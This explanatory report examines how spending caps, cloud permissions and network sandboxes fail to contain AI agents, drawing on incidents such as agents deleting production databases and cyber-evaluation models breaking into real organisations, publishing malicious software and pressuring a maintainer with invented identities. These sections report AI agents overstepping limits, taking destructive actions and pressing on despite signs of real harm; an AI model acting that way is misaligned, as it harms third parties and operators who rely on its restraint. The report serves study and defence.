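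Willison argues that hard caps should be on by default and that customers should have to tick a box to remove them. Willison expects most businesses to prefer website errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, although they may object to their websites failing because of a budget. The case for a default cap seems stronger for agents than for websites, since no customers are waiting for most of an agent's work. The agent needs its own project, though, because on Amazon a runaway agent would also take down a company website in the same project.

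### Gemini caps that did not hold

Google introduced caps for the Gemini API on 16 March 2026, four months before the caps for its wider cloud. Customers set them in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, there is a delay of about ten minutes in enforcing the caps, and users are responsible for what they spend in that time. Google's *Billing* adds that long-running tasks, including "agent sessions", may exceed the cap. Google doesn't give a maximum for the excess.

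Google also imposes a monthly cap on each billing account, even if the customer sets none. The cap starts at $250 and rises automatically to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. It rises to at least $20,000 once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed. Payments for any Google Cloud product count, so paying the bill for a runaway agent can help to raise the account's cap.

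A prepaid balance also limits spending, because Google stops the customer's requests when the balance reaches zero. But Google recommends automatic reloading, which charges the customer's card whenever the balance runs low. With reloading on, the balance no longer limits spending unless the customer also sets a monthly maximum for reloads.

Users on Google's developer forum have reported many overruns. The reports are unverified, and the documented delay could explain some of the smaller overruns. In *Google AI Studio's billing traps*, a user reports ending up €1.85 in debt as agents used up the last of a prepaid balance. A reply in *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?* attributes a similar debt to a batch job that finished before the meter had counted it.

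A ten-minute delay can hardly explain the larger overruns. David (2026), in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, reports a cap of €600 and spending of €1,006.55, with €409.29 of it on 30 and 31 May. The project must have spent about €597 before those two days, so nearly all of the €409 came after it had reached the cap. To overrun by that much in ten minutes, it would have had to spend at a rate of about €2,400 an hour and then almost stop. That is possible, since the charges were unauthorised, according to the title, and a thief can use a key quickly. But it seems more likely that the cap took effect very late or not at all.

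The complaint most relevant to agents is *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* (2026). A user gave a 65,000-token document to Deep Research Max, a Google agent for long research tasks. The agent reported an error, and the billing page showed no tokens used, so the user raised the cap from €1 to €8 and tried again. Four days later Google emailed to say it had paused the service. By then the user was €138 over the cap, and the account had recorded more than 26 million input tokens. If the agent ran for 92 hours, as the user believes, it spent about €1.60 an hour, and a ten-minute delay would have cost about 26 cents.

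This overrun may fall under Google's exception for agent sessions, in which case Google broke no promise. That would hardly reassure an operator, because agent caps are meant for long, unsupervised sessions. The user sensibly checked the meter before raising the cap, but the meter showed zero while the agent was apparently still working.

Several Google users had spending caps that did not stop charges caused by a billing error, which Google later confirmed. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), users compared their bills with their own logs. One had made 268 calls to the model over two days and was billed for 30,573 web searches. Google replied that its billing system was misconfigured and had charged customers for more searches than they had used. One user with a cap of 30 Singapore dollars received a bill for more than 100. Another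 wrote that the spending shown next to the cap still did not include the false charges, which suggests that the cap and the bill used different totals.

A Google employee wrote in the *Sudden Cost Spike* thread that the caps "should have caught this issue even if it was a bug". Google reported in the next update that it had reproduced the fault and was investigating a fix. Meanwhile, a user who had received a refund had the opposite problem, as the system kept blocking their requests after 30 to 60 minutes on the grounds that prepaid credit had run out, although the account was set to be billed after use.

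During the April 2026 billing error, some users had spending caps that did not halt the charges. This also weakens an argument PPC Land made a month earlier about a similar error. In August 2025, a wrong price setting led Google to charge some Gemini users for images they had never generated, and one developer reported a bill of more than $70,000. PPC Land argued that a cap of, for example, $100 would have halted those charges. A cap offers little protection against billing errors if it depends on the same system or misses part of the bill.

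Forum complaints, like post-mortems, are one-sided, so they can't be used to estimate how often Gemini caps fail. But given the confirmed fault and the 92-hour report, operators should not treat ten minutes as a guaranteed maximum.

### Costs that a cap does not cover

An agent's spending includes the model calls that produce its decisions and may include machines and services it rents through its tools. A cap on model calls limits only the first. The $6,531 in the DN42 case was Amazon's bill for the second, so even a perfect cap on model calls might never have triggered.

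Google's cloud spending caps don't cover all spending even within a single project, because ordinary virtual machines are not among the four eligible services. Reaching a cap on the Gemini API also doesn't shut down machines that are already running. Suppose the planner's agent uses a Gemini model and rents several large machines, which cost more than its model calls. When the agent reaches its cap, Google refuses the next model call, so the agent can no longer decide to shut the machines down, and they keep adding charges until a person steps in.

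Amazon's new limit would stop the machines too, if they belong to the same project. But as Torii points out, each provider's cap covers only what that provider bills. Amazon, for example, has no record of what the same team spends on Gemini. If the planner sets a $200 cap with each of three providers, the agent could spend $600, plus any overshoot, and a fourth provider would have no cap.

Operators can monitor machine launches rather than charges. InfoQ notes that Amazon's activity log records a launch within minutes, while the charge may take a day to appear. An alert on large launches would have given the DN42 operator a chance to stop the agent on the first morning. An alert does not block a launch, so InfoQ also recommends a policy that forbids expensive machine types in accounts that agents use. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, thinks that an agent restricted to small machines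 "caps its own damage", but that holds only if something also limits how many machines it can launch.

AWS's guidance on agents follows this order of priorities. It places account budgets and basic alerts at the second level of maturity. At the third level, operators set limits for each task and each day, and software automatically stops an agent after a certain number of steps or tokens. Those limits use counts available while the agent is working, so they don't depend on the bill. They still have to cover the machines the agent rents, because a few steps and very few tokens are enough to start a machine that runs all month.

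## How do permission controls fail when an agent holds the credentials?

A spending cap will not stop an agent from deleting a database, because deletion lowers the bill. A compute quota will not stop it either, so operators have to rely on permissions. In the best-documented failures, the permission check worked as designed but allowed a deletion the operator had never intended, because somebody had given the agent, or a key it could reach, more access than the task required.

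### From credential to decision

Every request to a cloud provider carries a credential, which is a secret key or token that shows which identity is making the request. An identity can belong to a person or a program. Either can take on a role, a named set of permissions for which the provider issues temporary credentials. Policies list which operations an identity or role may perform and on which resources.

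Suppose the transport planner's agent has a role for analysing tickets, with a policy that lets it read the ticket files and start machines. If the agent asks to delete the timetable database with this role, AWS refuses because no policy statement allows it. But if the agent sends the same request with the planner's own credentials, and the planner can delete the database, AWS deletes it. AWS checks the credential and cannot tell who or what is using it.

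An operator can attach policies in several places, which makes their combined effect hard to predict. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an operation within one account needs permission from either the identity's policy or the resource's policy, not both. As long as the policy on a set of ticket files lets an agent read them, removing that permission from the agent's role doesn't block access unless the operator also adds an explicit denial.

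Other policies only narrow what a role can do. A permissions boundary sets the most that a role may do, and a session policy restricts it for a single session. Leaving out one of these policies doesn't cause a refusal, as leaving out a policy that grants access would. If nobody sets a boundary, AWS skips that check, and if nobody supplies a session policy, AWS uses a default that removes no permissions. Suppose the planner's employer writes a session policy but forgets to include it in the script that starts the agent. The agent then gets everything the role allows, and no error appears.

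Even when an AWS permissions boundary is in place, it does not always block the actions it leaves out. If a resource's policy grants access directly to the agent's session instead of to its role, only an explicit denial in the boundary blocks that access. An operator who wants to be sure that an agent cannot delete a database should therefore deny the deletion explicitly.

### Common ways to grant too much

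Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, under which each identity gets only the permissions its task requires. The rule is tedious to apply because a precise policy takes time to write and any missing permission stops the work with an error. Engineers are therefore tempted to let an agent manage all databases when it only needs to read one.

Many agents don't have a role of their own. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop typically runs its commands under the engineer's account, so it can do whatever the engineer can. If the engineer is senior, that may include changing the systems customers depend on.

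Stored keys are another source of excess access. The temporary credentials for a role expire, but a long-lived key works until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date, as the key behind the DN42 bill did. Engineers often save such keys in configuration files or in environment variables (settings that programs on the machine can read). An agent that searches files as part of its work will come across them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer instead and exposed live passwords.

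Teams usually keep a test copy of their system, called staging, separate from production, the live system that customers use. The separation fails if a credential stored for test work also gives access to production. This error is hard to notice because the credential works in every test.

### Amazon and the Financial Times

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an AWS outage the previous December, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people who ran them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval,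 which such changes normally required.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the brief interruption had affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before any action unless the user changes that setting.

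The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. This correction does not establish what the AI tool did there.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree on a good deal about the December outage. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and the sources agree that the agent had an engineer's permissions. The two sides disagree about whether it matters that an agent was using the role.

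Amazon is right that the permission check would have let a person delete the environment too, but that doesn't show how likely a person was to do it. An engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller repair before removing a live system. To compare the two, we would need to know how many times per thousand changes engineers with such roles delete live environments, and how many times Kiro does. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The newspaper's sources described two incidents without saying how many changes the tools had made safely.

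After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder argues that this seems inconsistent with the explanation that a user made an error. I give this objection little weight, because a second reviewer is a sensible remedy for an overly broad role, whoever is using it. The Stack raises a better objection, that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

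A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes the company as saying that only one outage involved AI. Amazon attributed that outage to systems that let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents had originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. Whatever AI's role, Amazon's own explanation in both cases is that its controls let one mistake do too much damage.

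### Two deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing a production database in February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a "state file". To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform set-up as an existing platform for online courses, although the agent had advised keeping them separate.

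Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets.

The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. When it could not finish deleting the duplicates one by one, it said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command instead. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it continue. But the old file listed the whole course platform, so Terraform deleted the network, the automatic backups and the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see in his own account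 and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev takes the blame, and a tired engineer could have made the same mistake, but permissions could have prevented it. The agent's task was to delete duplicates, yet its access also covered the production database and its backups. An explicit denial on those resources would have stopped the command from deleting them. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

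The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do so, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

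Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The project had written instructions against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them, just as nothing enforces a spending limit written in a prompt. When asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though this one fits the events.

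Crane and Railway disagree about how the token came to have such broad access. Crane writes that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. This token had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

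Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes ordinary tokens as differing in which projects they can access, and he mentions fine-grained permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS presumably wanted to manage its live service's domains, and a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database.

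The two cases call for different restrictions. Grigorev's agent needed permission to delete, but only the duplicates. Crane's token needed access to production, but did not need permission to delete anything there. A policy that restricted only operations or only resources would have left one of the databases exposed.

Crane wrote the account about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old and customers were rebuilding their bookings by hand. Railway, which had kept separate disaster backups, later recovered all the data. It now holds every deletion requested through its API for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

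### How common is excess access?

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell tools for finding and removing excess permissions and so have an interest in large numbers. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of non-human identities had excessive permissions that it rates as critical, compared with 37 per cent of human ones. More than a third of those non-human identities were inactive. Tenable scanned cloud and company systems with its own product between April and October 2025, and until December for some of the AI findings. Its summary does not give the number of organisations or explain what makes excessive permissions critical.

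Tenable also found that about 70 per cent of the roles for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive, which suggests that teams create them for an experiment and then forget them. In 18 per cent of organisations, Amazon's AI services could take on at least one role with excessive permissions. The 18 per cent includes any organisation with even one such role among thousands.

An earlier study by Varonis, another security vendor, covered 1,000 real IT environments. AWSInsider (2025) reports that the study found tens of thousands of permission rules per AWS account, thousands of which Varonis judged too broad or risky. Nobody can review that many rules by hand, and some will contradict what the people who wrote them intended.

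For *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, analysed data from thousands of its customers' organisations, mostly from September 2026. Among AWS users with an active long-lived key, the share whose oldest key was more than three years old rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2026. For program accounts on Google Cloud, it rose from about 17 to 29 per cent. The equivalent share at Microsoft peaked at about 17 per cent in 2024 and has since fallen to 13. Datadog's customers may not be typical, but the trend is more informative than a single percentage if its mix of customers has not changed much.

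AI services are adding more long-lived keys. Nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini have such keys for it, according to Datadog, compared with 17 per cent of those that use Bedrock. Microsoft creates them automatically for its AI resources, and 97 per cent of organisations on its cloud leave that default unchanged. Defaults probably explain much of the difference between the providers.

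None of these figures directly measures how many identities hold permissions they never use. Measuring that requires comparing the permissions in each identity's policies with a log of the operations it has performed. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer makes this comparison and, according to Datadog, which links to the tool, lists unused roles, credentials and permissions across a customer's accounts. An operator can therefore measure excess permissions in its own systems more reliably than it can infer them from a vendor's average. The result depends on the period the log covers, since an engineer may need the permission to restore a backup only once in several years.

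### Why agents use what people leave alone

Much of this excess access has been harmless for years because people usually know which system is live, worry about breaking it, and often don't know what else their keys can do. The agent tried to delete storage with a token for managing domains, which Crane would never have done, and the token worked.

Abdelwahab says agents differ from Railway's human customers in several ways. They work faster, take more steps, and act on an interpretation of the task that can drift from what the user asked. They often do not distinguish staging from production, and after a mistake they tend to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. These are a hosting company's impressions, published the week its own interface deleted a customer's data without confirmation, so Railway had some reason to stress the agent's part. Still, the impressions agree with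 much of Crane's account.

Both deletions also began with an obstacle. Crane's agent ran into mismatched credentials, and Grigorev's could not remove the duplicates one at a time. An engineer might have asked a colleague at that point, but operators use agents so that work continues without such questions. An agent that looks for a workaround will sometimes find one through a permission nobody knew it had. Excess access allows more of these workarounds to succeed.

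The number of attempts matters as well. If each change has a probability *p* of misusing an excess permission, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in *n* changes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an engineer makes 1,000 changes a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing an overly broad role (an invented figure), the chance of at least one misuse that year is about 1 per cent. For a group of agents that makes 50,000 changes at the same error rate, the chance is about 39 per cent, and if the agents are five times as likely to err, it is about 92 per cent. So even if Amazon is right that AI tools make no more mistakes per change than people do, an overly broad role would still be more dangerous when given to agents that make many more changes.

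Lists of real incidents can't be used to estimate *p* because they leave out the changes that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, for example, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

Operators who remove the excess permission don't need an estimate, because a request that AWS refuses does no damage however often an agent repeats it. They can trim a person's role to the permissions that the log shows in use. That works less well for an agent whose tasks vary, since its next task may need a permission that isn't in the log.

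A narrower alternative is to give the agent its own role and add a session policy for each task. The policy for the planner's ticket analysis would need only a few lines. For an open-ended job such as "fix the website", nobody can list the necessary operations in advance, so the operator may have to settle for explicitly denying the few operations that cannot be undone and keeping every other credential off the machine where the agent runs.

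## How do network limits fail?

Permissions protect only the systems whose policies the operator controls. If the transport planner's agent contacts a third party's website, the permissions in the planner's cloud account don't restrict what it does there. To block such contact, the operator needs an outbound network control.

The best-documented failures of limits on AI agents are failures of network limits. They happened in 2026, during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The AI companies, their testing partner and a government institute have since published counts, dates and, in some cases, experiments on why the agents acted as they did.

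### How an outbound rule works

An operator can limit an agent's outbound traffic with a blocklist, which lets through every address except those listed, or an allowlist, which blocks every address except those listed. An allowlist is the safer choice for an agent because people forget entries in both, but only a missing allowlist entry stops the agent's work and gets noticed.

Outgoing traffic is usually allowed unless someone writes a rule to block it, because ordinary programs need to download updates. A container in Kubernetes, for example, can contact any address until an administrator creates a network policy. If the network software doesn't support such policies, Kubernetes still accepts and stores the policy, but nothing enforces it, and an administrator who reads the settings will think the network is closed.

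A network rule that works may also cover too few machines. Suppose the planner's sandbox may contact only one database server, but that server has unrestricted internet access. If the agent can run commands on the server, it can reach the internet from there, even though the sandbox's rule still works. A network limit therefore has to cover every machine the agent can use.

### An open path at Irregular

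Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for their developers before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". The models run without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the developers want to know what the models can do. Only the network limit then keeps the attacks inside the exercise.

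On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a limit on internet access had failed. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in six runs, where a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular had left internet access open without either company knowing.

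Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's in the exercise. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it, and through one of them the model reached a security company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

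The open internet connection was in a different place each time. Opus 4.7's own container had a direct connection. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own access.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The July search had covered runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have got online, but it missed a set that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from well beyond its cybersecurity tests. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

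The January run reached the internet by the same path that the research model used later, so the path was probably open for months. The failure was silent, and even the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

Three of the four incidents began when the agent could not finish its task, much like the two database deletions. Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag. The research model lost its target when the exercise's 24-hour time limit shut the machine down, as intended. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of a second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's test software. It tried to quit seven more times before the run ended.

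A working way to quit the task might have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

Two of the incidents ended only because of other limits. Mythos 5's session timed out while the model was preparing more harmful software, and the early Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

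Misconfigured sandboxes are apparently not unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that a review of the company's recent tests found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of". None led to a break-in outside the sandbox, and Anthropic does not say how many misconfigurations it found.

### Irregular's account and OpenAI's

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, in which the model plays a malicious employee. The engineers had invented a company name and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with that name. The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target. The model kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

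Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to find because they were rare and came late, and because the logs of a cyberattack exercise are full of suspicious activity that is legitimate there. Agents may have had internet access in every run of the exercise, but the figure includes only the runs in which an agent did something online that it shouldn't have.

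Irregular attributes all the disclosures to one scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The companies may be counting different things. The coincidence of names explains only the Opus 4.7 runs, but all of the incidents required an open path to the internet.

Neither account explains which setting was wrong or who was supposed to check it. Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding between the companies. Irregular writes that access was open unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. It promises to document each exercise's set-up more clearly with its customers. Perhaps each company assumed that the other had confirmed the network was closed.

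The invented domain name was also a kind of setting, and it could become wrong without anybody changing it. Even a thorough check is valid only until somebody registers the name, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before every run. Internet standards reserve certain endings, such as ".test", so nobody can register names that use them. A target with such a name would be safer but look less like a real company.

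OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached a real website from one of Irregular's exercises. The circumstances were nearly the same. The prompt denied internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the fictional target shared its name with a real site. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about its own findings. Irregular writes that the incident involved "a few" of its customers, so one supplier's error had removed the same safeguard for several AI companies.

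### Access left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs.

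In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had left the internet open so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The firewall was configured correctly and allowed exactly what the policy permitted, but this was much more than AISI meant to allow. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

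In some runs, another configuration error made matters worse when a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even with the correct instructions.

AISI noticed its problem much sooner than Irregular and its customers noticed theirs. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Irregular's problem should have been easier to detect, because any traffic from a supposedly sealed exercise to the internet is a sign of failure, whereas AISI had to distinguish harmful traffic from expected downloads. But someone has to look for that traffic, and people have little reason to monitor a path they think is closed.

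On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident prompted Anthropic's review.

### Reading a website and writing to it

AISI now plans to use finer network controls in these exercises, like those it already used in its other tests. A simple allowlist would have solved only part of the problem. The agent made its most serious attempt on GitHub, which an operator could easily have allowed because it is also one of the main places to download software tools. To allow downloads but block contributions, a gateway has to examine each request as well as its destination. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway can usually see only which site the agent is contacting unless the operator sets it up to decrypt the traffic.

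The same problem appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), a report on what Claude models did on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, but not in one well-known case, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form with an invented sighting. The model needed access to the page to do its job, and a rule based on addresses treats reading a page and submitting its form the same way.

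Anthropic had relied on written instructions for that distinction. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Because the instructions were a blocklist, they allowed any action their author had not thought to prohibit.

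The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic considers the cases in this report "significantly less severe" than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. But it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

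### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been instructed to attack and told that nothing real was in reach, so they "arguably reasonably" took what they found for part of the exercise. It also noted that none of the models pursued a goal of its own, and that its newest model stopped when it recognised a real company.

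By September, Anthropic had changed its position. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It still blamed the misconfiguration but now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and their recklessness, a willingness to keep trying even when this could cause harm.

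The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the context. The copies rated 79 per cent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described what it saw as part of a simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. The model could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but seldom did so while working on the task.

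Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the software, then let the model continue. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the new evidence. If a mistaken belief had been the main reason it went ahead, correcting that belief should have changed what it did.

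Other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company had agreed to take part. The research model's decision to stop, for which Anthropic gave it credit in July, now looks like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

These replays are limited because they begin mid-run, after the model has already done much of what the researchers want to explain, and because other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

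AISI's investigation of its own incident strengthened the case for a fault in the models, because nobody there had told the agents that they had no internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every replay, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often went ahead where they had said it would cause harm. A false statement in the prompt therefore can't be the only cause of such behaviour.

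Irregular, by contrast, does not think its main incident reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken into it. But the poor protection does not explain why the models tried to break in.

Anthropic develops the models, so the September explanation suited it less than the July one. That and the amount of testing behind the September explanation are reasons to take it more seriously. Anthropic also identifies a mistake it made in training Mythos 5, which was to leave out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It did so partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now thinks this probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate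 the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a more careful model would have done less harm after finding the open path. The operational cause matters more for judging how reliable network limits are, because the limit had already failed before the agents did anything, including in runs where the agent never noticed. The agent's behavior determines how much harm such a failure does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

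### "You have no access" and "do not use access"

One lesson Anthropic drew in August was to phrase boundaries in prompts as instructions rather than claims. It now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet", for example, instead of "You do not have internet access".

The instruction and the claim have much the same effect as long as the network is closed. The claim may be slightly more useful, because it keeps the agent from wasting time on connections that will fail. If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still prohibits the agent from using it, but the claim is false and never prohibited anything.

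A false claim can also do more harm than silence, because it changes how the agent interprets what it finds. If the agent really has no internet access, then any website it reaches must be a simulation, however genuine it looks. Suppose the agent is confident to a degree *q* that the prompt is correct. Suppose also that a simulated website would show any given sign of being real with probability *s*, and that a real one always shows it. After *n* independent signs, the probability that the website is real is

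(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*ⁿ).

With invented but plausible values of 99 per cent for *q* and 20 per cent for *s*, a single sign leaves the agent only about 5 per cent sure that the website is real. An agent that started out undecided, with no such claim in its prompt, would be about 83 per cent sure after the same sign. The misled agent's mistake is reasonable at that point.

The belief that the website is simulated does not stay reasonable for long. After three signs that the website is real, the misled agent should be about 56 per cent sure that it is, and after five, about 97 per cent. These figures assume that the signs are independent. In practice they are not, because a very good simulation would produce all of them together, so an agent would need more signs to be as sure. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and most of the results looked real to copies of the same model,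 so the false claim can explain its early mistakes but hardly the whole run.

Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the software, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. When it published, almost none did, although it had seen far more evidence by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that the environment "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". The first half fairly describes the misconfiguration, but Anthropic's experiments cast doubt on the claim that the model believed it.

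Training may make a model more likely to believe a false statement in its prompt that it has no internet access. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Being told that they have no internet access gives them another reason to assume this.

The sentence "you do not have internet access" can also mislead people. Its writer is usually describing the planned set-up, not the result of a test, but later readers may take it as confirmation that the network is closed. If a reviewer then finds a real company's name in a transcript, they may assume, as the agent did, that the name is part of the exercise.

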